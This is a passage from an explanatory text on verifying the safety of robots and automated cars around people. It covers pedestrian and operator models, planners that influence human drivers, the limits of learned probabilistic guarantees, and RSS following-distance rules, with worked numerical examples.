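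| Collect litter | 0.215 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Follow the walkway | 0.369 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |

The model uses only the nearest obstacle, so it doesn't determine which of the two she will try to avoid. Junges and colleagues leave that choice open. If it is the one on the right, stepping straight has a total value of

0.414 × (−0.67) + 0.215 × 2.4 + 0.369 × 1.14 = 0.66.

The softmax formula then turns the totals into probabilities. It contains a temperature τ, which is 1 divided by the sensitivity λ, so a low temperature means that she nearly always takes the best step. At τ = 0.075, a value they used in many of their models, the results are:

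| Obstacle she avoids | Totals (left, straight, right) | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one on the right | 0.54, 0.66, 0.30 | 16% | 83% | 0.7% |
| The one on the left | 0.53, 0.94, 0.43 | 0.5% | 99.4% | 0.1% |

If a robot is about to enter the square ahead and to the left of her, the chance that she steps there too is either 16% or 0.5%, and the verifier uses whichever is worse for the robot. The chance also depends on the temperature. At τ = 0.5, which Junges and colleagues also tried, she steps left 35% of the time if she is avoiding the obstacle on the right.

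Exact ties are rare on a real sidewalk but common on a grid. Junges and colleagues could break them by a fixed rule, such as picking the obstacle closest to straight ahead, but this makes the model smaller and less faithful. They warn that how ties are resolved can make a huge difference to the walker's behaviour. Since nobody has evidence for the rule, that is a good reason to leave ties unresolved.

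### What it costs to compute

Adding a robot multiplies the number of states, because the model has to record the robot's position and direction, and whose turn it is. On an 8 × 8 grid with seven objects, the game had 16 million states. Building it took about 20 hours, and finding the robot's best plan for crossing without a collision took another three. An 11 × 11 grid took 198 hours just to build.

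Better software has since cut much of this computing time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' program stores a game as a compact diagram that merges repeated parts, instead of listing every state. For a game of almost the same size, in which a robot navigates safely around a human on an 8 × 8 grid, the program took 4.8 seconds to build the model and under three minutes to check it.

The verification results showed that the human model is now the greater weakness. On a grid 20 squares across, most simulated walkers needed more than 30 steps to reach the other side, so they probably walked in wavy lines. Junges and colleagues explain that the model rewards a walker for reaching a point on the walkway but doesn't penalise walking in circles. The model also often lets the walker wander off the grid, and some table entries are odd outliers. A robot's plan based on this model suits a pedestrian who walks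 strangely, and may work less well when someone walks straight at the robot.

### Sets of probabilities

An engineer can give a human choice a range of probabilities instead of fixing one probability or leaving the choice completely open. An interval model sets a lower and an upper limit on each uncertain probability, and the verifier checks the requirement against the worst values within those limits. The only change to value iteration is that, where a human choice has uncertain probabilities, the program uses the allowed probabilities that give the lowest expected value.

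The earlier example of the drone with a long and a short road has only two states where anyone makes a choice. If the operator picks X with probability q, the short road succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.3q. This is higher than the long road's 0.7 when q is above 1/3. Suppose the only evidence about q is a log of past choices, and the engineer uses a 95% confidence interval.

| Logged choices of X | Interval for q | Worst case for the short road | Road the drone takes |
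|---|---|---|---|
| no log | 0–100% | 0.60 | long |
| 4 out of 5 | 28–99% | 0.69 | long |
| 8 out of 10 | 44–97% | 0.73 | short |
| 24 out of 30 | 61–92% | 0.78 | short |
| q known to be 80% | 80% | 0.84 | short |

The observed share is 80% in each of the three logs, but after five choices the drone still plans as if it had almost no data on the operator. After 30 it can rely on 0.78, provided that the interval contains the true probability. A larger model has many intervals, and at 95% confidence each has up to a one-in-20 chance of being wrong. If 20 independent intervals each have exactly that chance, all of them are right only 36% of the time. The engineer therefore has to widen each interval to be 95% confident in the whole proof.

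Feng and colleagues propose the same idea for choices with more than two options and call it an "admissible operating region". With three roads, all the possible sets of probabilities form a triangle, and each corner stands for always picking one particular road. A fixed distribution is a point in the triangle, an open choice is the whole triangle, and the engineer can choose any smaller triangle inside it. Only the smaller triangle's corners need checking, because an average over the roads is always lowest at a corner.

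They also suggest using the check to decide which data to collect. The engineer finds the corner that limits the mission most, observes operators to see whether anyone behaves that way, and shrinks the region if nobody does. This improves the result efficiently, but shrinking the region repeatedly until the mission looks good enough favours assumptions that the designer wants to be true. Deciding in advance how much evidence is needed to remove a corner would be safer.

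The region can cover several operators, or one who changes during a mission, as long as the verifier may pick a new distribution from it at every visit. Similarly, in the sidewalk game, the walker's chance of stepping left may lie anywhere between 0.5% and 16%, because the tie stays unresolved and the verifier could also mix the two cases.

### Would the operator do the same under the new plan?

Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators and state that their numbers are fictional, though consistent with trends in research on human performance. The fatigue factor of 0.7, for example, fits a study in which people's response rates in a monitoring task levelled off at 70–80% of their initial value. This makes the numbers suitable for demonstrating the method, which was the researchers' aim.

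Real records would fix only part of the problem, because operators made the recorded choices while flying with an earlier plan. The model keeps the probabilities the same whatever the drone does. Feng and colleagues suggest a library of habits, such as taking the bridge half the time at a certain kind of crossing. But an operator who knows which waypoint is still unvisited will probably choose the road that leads there. If a new plan visits the waypoints in a different order, she'll reach the same crossing with a different waypoint left to visit, and the old percentages may not apply.

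More automation can also change the operator's workload, which the drone model represents as a coin toss. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a simulator study of advanced military helicopter cockpits, in which flying with a single pilot raised workload despite the new technology. The survey also mentions hidden Markov models, which infer an operator's unobserved state from her actions and predict her next ones. These models can track a change in behaviour during a mission, but they too are trained on behaviour with existing systems.

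This problem arises constantly in systems that share control with a person. In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019), people steer a simulated wheelchair or drone, and a program infers their strategy from their commands. The program then computes a corrected strategy that meets the requirement and blends the machine's commands with the person's. If the wheelchair turns less sharply than its user asked, she may push the stick harder, and the blended result is then no longer what the program verified. More commands can be used to refine the human model, but the paper describes collecting them before the blending starts.

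In the sidewalk study, by contrast, the pedestrian reacts too little. Junges and colleagues had no data on how people respond to a moving robot, so they tried one walker who ignores it and another who treats it as a fixed obstacle. Neither steps aside to let the robot through or stops to see what it does, though patrons in the cafeteria did both.

An engineer can deploy the plan cautiously, record how operators respond, and recompute. The new plan may change their behaviour again, so this process may not settle. An interval helps if it is wide enough to include the new behaviour, but records from before the change can't show how wide it must be. Feng and colleagues also want to show operators the trade-off between mission time and zone entries, to help them set priorities. An operator who sees that avoiding the zones takes more than twice as long may start picking the roads through them,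 which would make the trade-off curve she was shown wrong.

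## Cars among human drivers: learned probabilities and fixed bounds

A drone's designers can train its operators and keep records on each of them, but an automated car's maker doesn't know the drivers around the car and can't instruct them. Those drivers also react to what the car does. Some engineers assume they respond in whatever way suits them best. Others estimate the probability of each response from recordings, or assume only that people's driving stays within fixed limits.

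### A driver who follows the car's lead

Many planners for automated cars predict where other cars will go and keep out of their way. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, notes that a car with such a planner may never merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop. The robot that froze in a crowd had much the same problem.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that takes the other driver's reaction into account. Let x be the current state of both cars, u_R the automated car's actions over the next few seconds, and u_H the driver's. R_R and R_H are the total rewards that the car and the driver get. The planner predicts that the driver will choose

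u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H),

and picks for the car

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)).

The car carries out the first action, observes what happens and plans again. This is a Stackelberg game like the one at the airport, with the car as leader. The researchers estimated R_H from people's driving by inverse reinforcement learning, the method also used for the sidewalk model.

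Dragan argues against using Nash equilibrium because it takes too long to compute, there are usually many equilibria and nobody knows which one the driver has in mind, and people don't make everyday decisions that way. A best response is simpler because the driver takes the car's plan as given and doesn't try to influence it. But like the worker at the aisle, she has to know the plan, which the car hasn't communicated to her.

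The planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, blocked two lanes to move her into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. Dragan reports that in a user study with a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward than when it treated the driver as a moving obstacle. People therefore tended to react as the plan required, but an average reward is little evidence of what happens with the occasional driver who doesn't.

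Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s and moves into the lane 15 metres ahead of a driver doing 30 m/s. If she brakes at 3 m/s² after one second, the gap shrinks to about 6 metres and she stays behind. If she doesn't react, she hits the car after three seconds, unless it replans and starts accelerating at 3 m/s² within about 2.2 seconds. If she speeds up at 2 m/s² to keep the car out of her lane, it has to start accelerating at 3 m/s² within 0.16 seconds or swerve back.

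Replanning works well when a wrong prediction only causes a delay. In another study that Dragan describes, 234 people solved route-planning puzzles online with a robot partner. The teams finished significantly faster when the robot updated its plan after each target the person reached. On a highway, however, a car may have too little time to correct its first wrong prediction.

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) point out that a driver may stop yielding to an autonomous car after it has merged in front of her several times, and may instead accelerate to pass it or shut it out. They tested planners on 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove a simulated car, each over more than 25 encounters. Existing methods influenced people in the first few encounters, but people then learned to avoid or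 ignore the robot. The researchers' own planner, which also estimates how a person's strategy is changing, kept its influence better. However, they measured influence rather than safety. Programming a car to always yield can also cause problems, because people may start to drive aggressively around it.

Drivers also differ from one another. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, therefore had the car estimate each driver's style and attention during the encounter. It gets an extra reward for reducing its uncertainty,

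H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}),

where b_t is its belief about the driver at time t and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If she is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, the entropy is 1 bit. A reaction that makes attention 90% likely lowers it to 0.47 bits. The car might edge towards her lane and see whether she slows down, which identified drivers significantly better than passive observation. But this test is most dangerous with a distracted driver, so the car has to leave enough room for one.

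In verification terms, the basic planner's allowed set contains a single strategy, the best response under an estimated reward. In her thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh treats safety as a further problem and analyses how errors in the learned reward could affect the whole system.

### A violation every three hours

Many researchers accept that they can't predict exactly what a driver will do, so they learn a region that will contain her path with probability 1 − δ and have the autonomous car stay out of it. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, asked how small δ has to be. If a car has a 0.1% chance of a safety violation every ten seconds, it will have one about every 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours.

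Their survey of published methods found no δ below 0.1%. The last column below assumes the chance applies to every ten seconds of driving.

| Model of the driver | Lowest δ in use | One violation about every |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network, quantile regression | 5% | 3 minutes |
| Noisily rational, hidden Markov, scenario optimisation | 1% | 17 minutes |
| Gaussian | 0.1% | 2.8 hours |
| For comparison: human drivers | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 years of non-stop driving, or longer |
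| For comparison: what Cheng and colleagues ask for | below 10⁻⁸ | 32 years, or longer |

A million cars that each drive an hour a day go through 360 million ten-second periods daily. With the target of δ = 10⁻⁸ per period, they would commit about four violations a day, compared with 360,000 at 0.1%.

To test whether any model can reach such a low δ, Cheng and colleagues used highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German highways. They cut the recordings into ten-second pieces. Each model received the first two seconds of a piece, along with the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and had to predict the remaining eight seconds.

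The test was easier than real driving in several ways. Every test case had close matches in the training data, with paths within two feet of each other for the first two seconds, so no model faced an unfamiliar situation. The models were given the lane the driver would end up in. A prediction counted as wrong only if the driver left the region within two seconds, because a real car would have planned again by then.

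The Gaussian model, which assumes that deviations follow a bell curve, was reasonably accurate for δ of 1% or more. For smaller δ, drivers left the predicted region far more often than expected. Combining up to four bell curves didn't help. The models' predicted probabilities for rare events were often wrong by several orders of magnitude.

More data doesn't fix this. Suppose drivers drift sideways with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. Under a bell curve, the chance of drifting more than a metre is about one in 1.7 million. If one driver in 10,000 swerves by a metre, the true rate is about 170 times higher. But adding those swerves to the data raises the fitted standard deviation by only a quarter of a millimetre.

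Even an accurate bell curve would be hard to use, because at a δ of about 10⁻⁷, the region around a car staying in its lane spread into the lanes on both sides. A planner that kept its car out of that region could hardly drive alongside another car.

The noisily rational model is the softmax model applied to driving. The natural way to score a path in this test is by its distance from the best prediction. This turns the model into a bell curve with the same errors.

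Quantile regression fits the smallest tube that contains all but a share δ of the recorded paths, without assuming a particular probability distribution. It did much better than the Gaussian model for δ above 10%, but became unreliable as δ fell, because hardly any recorded paths lay outside the tube. The smallest δ at which it was accurate was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If that trend continues, reaching 10⁻⁸ would take trillions of kilometres of recordings. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

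That projection extends far beyond the data, but a theorem about learning supports it. The number of examples needed to learn such a region grows at least in proportion to 1/δ, whatever the method. The same limit applies to the probability ranges an engineer might use for a drone operator.

Scenario optimisation draws a region around all the paths seen in similar situations and calculates δ from their number. It was the only one of the four methods that erred towards safety. In one test on the highway data, about 5% of drivers left the region, compared with the 14% the method allowed for. But even 40,000 similar paths only brought δ down to about 10⁻⁴, or one violation every 28 hours. Generative models, which produce random examples of what a driver might do, would need at least 100 million examples for each decision, which would take almost two months at 0.05 seconds per example.

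This is strong evidence against relying on a learned distribution alone, since the models failed under better conditions than any real car will have. The cars wouldn't necessarily crash at these rates, because a driver who leaves the predicted region usually doesn't hit anyone. If a backup system prevented a crash in 999 of every 1,000 such cases, predictions with δ = 10⁻⁵ would be enough. However, Cheng and colleagues warn that multiplying the failure rates in this way requires independent systems, which isn't a fair assumption for predictions of human behaviour. A backup that relies on the same assumptions about drivers is likely to fail in the same situations.

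### Losing confidence after a surprise

One response is to let the model notice when it is wrong. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, do this for a robot moving among people indoors. They use the softmax model but don't fix its sensitivity, which they call β. The program considers several values and updates their probabilities after each observed action u in state z:

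new belief in β ∝ P(u | z, β) × old belief in β.

(It does the same for the person's possible destinations.) When a low β becomes more likely, the predicted region spreads out and the robot keeps further away.

Lu and colleagues use the values 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 as an illustration. Suppose the model starts by giving each value equal probability, and a person can go straight or turn, with turning worth 2 points less to her. After she has gone straight ten times, the model gives her a 6% chance of turning next. If she turns, the figure rises to 12%, and after a second turn to 23%. The model adapts quickly, but only after the first unexpected move, which in traffic may already cause a crash.

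Earlier versions of this method were too slow for a fast robot or more than about two people. Lu and colleagues ran thousands of simulated walkers in parallel on a graphics processor, which let them predict one person's movements 125 times a second. Their robot moved among up to five people at up to 1.1 m/s in a room of about 10 by 5 metres.

At first the predictions covered most of the free floor, which made the robot too cautious. To make it more useful, the researchers had the program assume that anyone standing still wouldn't suddenly move off at high speed. The smaller set of predicted movements therefore leaves out a standing person who breaks into a run. The robot had some near-misses, which the researchers attribute to tracking errors and differences between the model and real people. They offer no safety proof and suggest adding worst-case methods to get stronger guarantees.

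### A margin based on past errors

Conformal risk control measures how wrong a predictor has been and adds a matching safety margin, without describing how people behave. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta et al., 2026) combines it with a rule that limits how fast a robot may approach someone.

Let d be the distance between them in metres and let h = d² − 1, so that h is negative when they are less than a metre apart. The robot must keep

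B = (rate of change of h) + h ≥ 0.

At a distance of 2 metres, h is 3, and the two may approach each other at up to 0.75 m/s. At 1.2 metres, the limit is 0.18 m/s. If the rule always holds, they never come closer than a metre. (The full rule also includes a small allowance for the time between the robot's decisions.)

The rate of change depends on how the person moves, so the robot has to use a prediction B̂. The program compares predicted and actual values in simulated encounters and looks for a margin λ such that the error |B − B̂| exceeds λ by no more than a small amount α on average. The chance that the excess in a given encounter is larger than ε is then at most α/ε. If the robot requires B̂ to be at least λ + α/γ, the rule will hold with probability at least 1 − γ.

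The guarantee covers only the next time step, starting from a safe position. Gonzales and colleagues aimed for about 99% per step, with steps of a tenth of a second. Over an eight-second encounter, which has 80 steps, that guarantees only about a 45% chance of staying safe throughout. To meet Cheng and colleagues' standard of 10⁻⁸ per ten seconds, γ would have to be 10⁻¹⁰. The extra margin α/γ would then be 100 million times as large, unless the average error shrank by the same factor.

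The proof also assumes that prediction errors have an upper limit and that conditions don't change much between the calibration data and real use. The second assumption is doubtful because the model of human movement came from recordings of pedestrians with no robot present.

Gonzales and colleagues tested the method in simulation only. In crowds, they ran 500 trials for each method:

| Method | Trials with a collision | Trials in which the robot reached its goal |
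|---|---|---|
| No allowance for uncertainty | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin that adapts to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin is a large improvement, but it falls well short of guaranteeing safety, since collisions still occurred in 3% of trials. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot missed its 99% target. A neural network estimates the margin during operation, and the proof doesn't account for the network's errors.

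### A safe following distance

Cheng and colleagues suggest writing down rules that road users must obey, instead of treating dangerous behaviour as random. For example, a driver who has slowed down to let someone merge must not then speed up and hit them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, had proposed a set of such rules in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its simplest rule sets a minimum following distance.

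Suppose an automated car with speed v follows a car with speed v_f. At worst, the leader brakes as hard as it can, at rate B_max, and stops after v_f²/(2·B_max). The follower needs a time ρ to respond, and at worst it accelerates at rate a during that time. It covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches speed v + aρ. Then it brakes at rate b or harder and stops within another (v + aρ)²/(2b). The follower stops behind the leader if the initial gap is more than

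d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2·B_max).

Comparing where the two cars stop is enough if b is no larger than B_max. Once the follower is the faster car, it stays faster until both have stopped, because the leader is losing speed at least as quickly. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. If the leader brakes less hard, it is further ahead at every moment, so the proof covers everything the leader might do within the limit.

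With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader, the distance is

30 + 1.5 + 136.1 − 56.3 ≈ 111 metres.

The next table changes one value at a time. The last column shows how many cars per hour could use a lane if every car were 5 metres long and kept this distance.

| Assumption | Distance | Cars per hour |
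|---|---|---|
| Values above | 111 m | 930 |
| Leader can stop instantly | 168 m | 630 |
| Follower brakes at only 3 m/s² | 157 m | 670 |
| Follower responds in half a second | 83 m | 1,220 |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² | 43 m | 2,240 |

By comparison, the common advice to stay two seconds behind gives a gap of 60 metres and a flow of about 1,660 cars an hour. If a car leaves 111 metres, another driver will often pull into the gap.

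When the automated car is following, the only assumption about the car ahead is its braking limit. The maker chooses or measures the other values. The proof uses no probabilities and does not depend on the lead driver's attention, mood or goal. The braking limit comes from tyres and road surfaces, so it is much easier to defend than a prediction of what a driver wants.

The assumption about the leader's braking can still be wrong, because a leader that hits a stationary truck stops almost instantly. A follower 111 metres behind would hit the wreck at about 21 m/s if it accelerated during its one-second response time and then braked at only 4 m/s². If it kept its speed for that second and then braked at 8 m/s², it would stop after 86 metres. The cautious values for the follower therefore provide some protection when the assumption about the leader fails, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

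### Who chooses the limits?

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions behind such models. Developers following it consider the behaviour of other road users that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning roughly that it is possible and happens at a credible rate. For common situations such as following a car, the standard lists what a safety model must make assumptions about, including how hard others may brake or accelerate and how long they take to respond. It doesn't prescribe the numbers, because suitable values depend on the place and conditions.

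This makes the allowed set explicit, so a regulator can question it. But two companies can both follow the standard, choose different limits and keep very different distances. Foreseeability also still depends on probability, because somebody has to judge how often cars brake at 9 m/s² to decide whether such braking is foreseeable. That judgement needs less data than a full model of driving, since it concerns a single number, and a cautious engineer can choose a limit that no car can exceed.

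In their 2019 paper *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast pointed out that braking depends on friction, slopes and curves, and that choosing values that allow for the worst combination can make a car much less able to drive normally. If the follower is on a slippery patch where it can brake at only 2 m/s² while the leader has reached dry road, the distance in the example above grows to about 248 metres. The car can estimate conditions as it drives and adjust the values, but then the proof depends on those estimates.

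Defenders of RSS reply, much as Dalrymple and colleagues did about world models, that stating such assumptions as numbers is better than leaving them inside a trained network. For example, a regulator who thinks 8 m/s² is too low can ask for 10, which changes the distance to 123 metres, but nobody can correct a learned model of drivers so directly.

Mobileye uses RSS in its driving systems and listed it among its core technologies in 2025. Regulators have adopted a similar idea without prescribing RSS. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

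### Blame and harm

RSS is designed to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash, which is a weaker requirement than never being in one. Suppose a driver cuts in 15 metres ahead at the same speed of 30 m/s and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². Even if the automated car starts braking just as hard one second later, it hits her car about 2.4 seconds after she started braking, at a relative speed of 8 m/s. Under RSS, she is to blame because she created the dangerous gap, but people in both cars may still be hurt.

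Another driver can always ram the car, so the requirement has to be weaker, as with passive safety for the robot in the crowd. RSS also has a rule requiring a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, even when someone else is at fault. This answers part of the objection, but the rule requires a best effort, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

RSS has to assume more about a driver behind the car than about one in front. It forbids cutting in too close, and its distance formula sets the minimum gap. For the car that merged at 25 m/s ahead of a driver doing 30 m/s, the same values require a gap of about 129 metres instead of 15. If the car keeps its speed, the driver has about 26 seconds to notice it instead of three.

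That calculation assumes that she responds within a second and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder if the car ahead brakes. These are duties, and she can fail to fulfil them. If she is asleep, she may hit the car from behind however carefully it merged, and under RSS she would be at fault.
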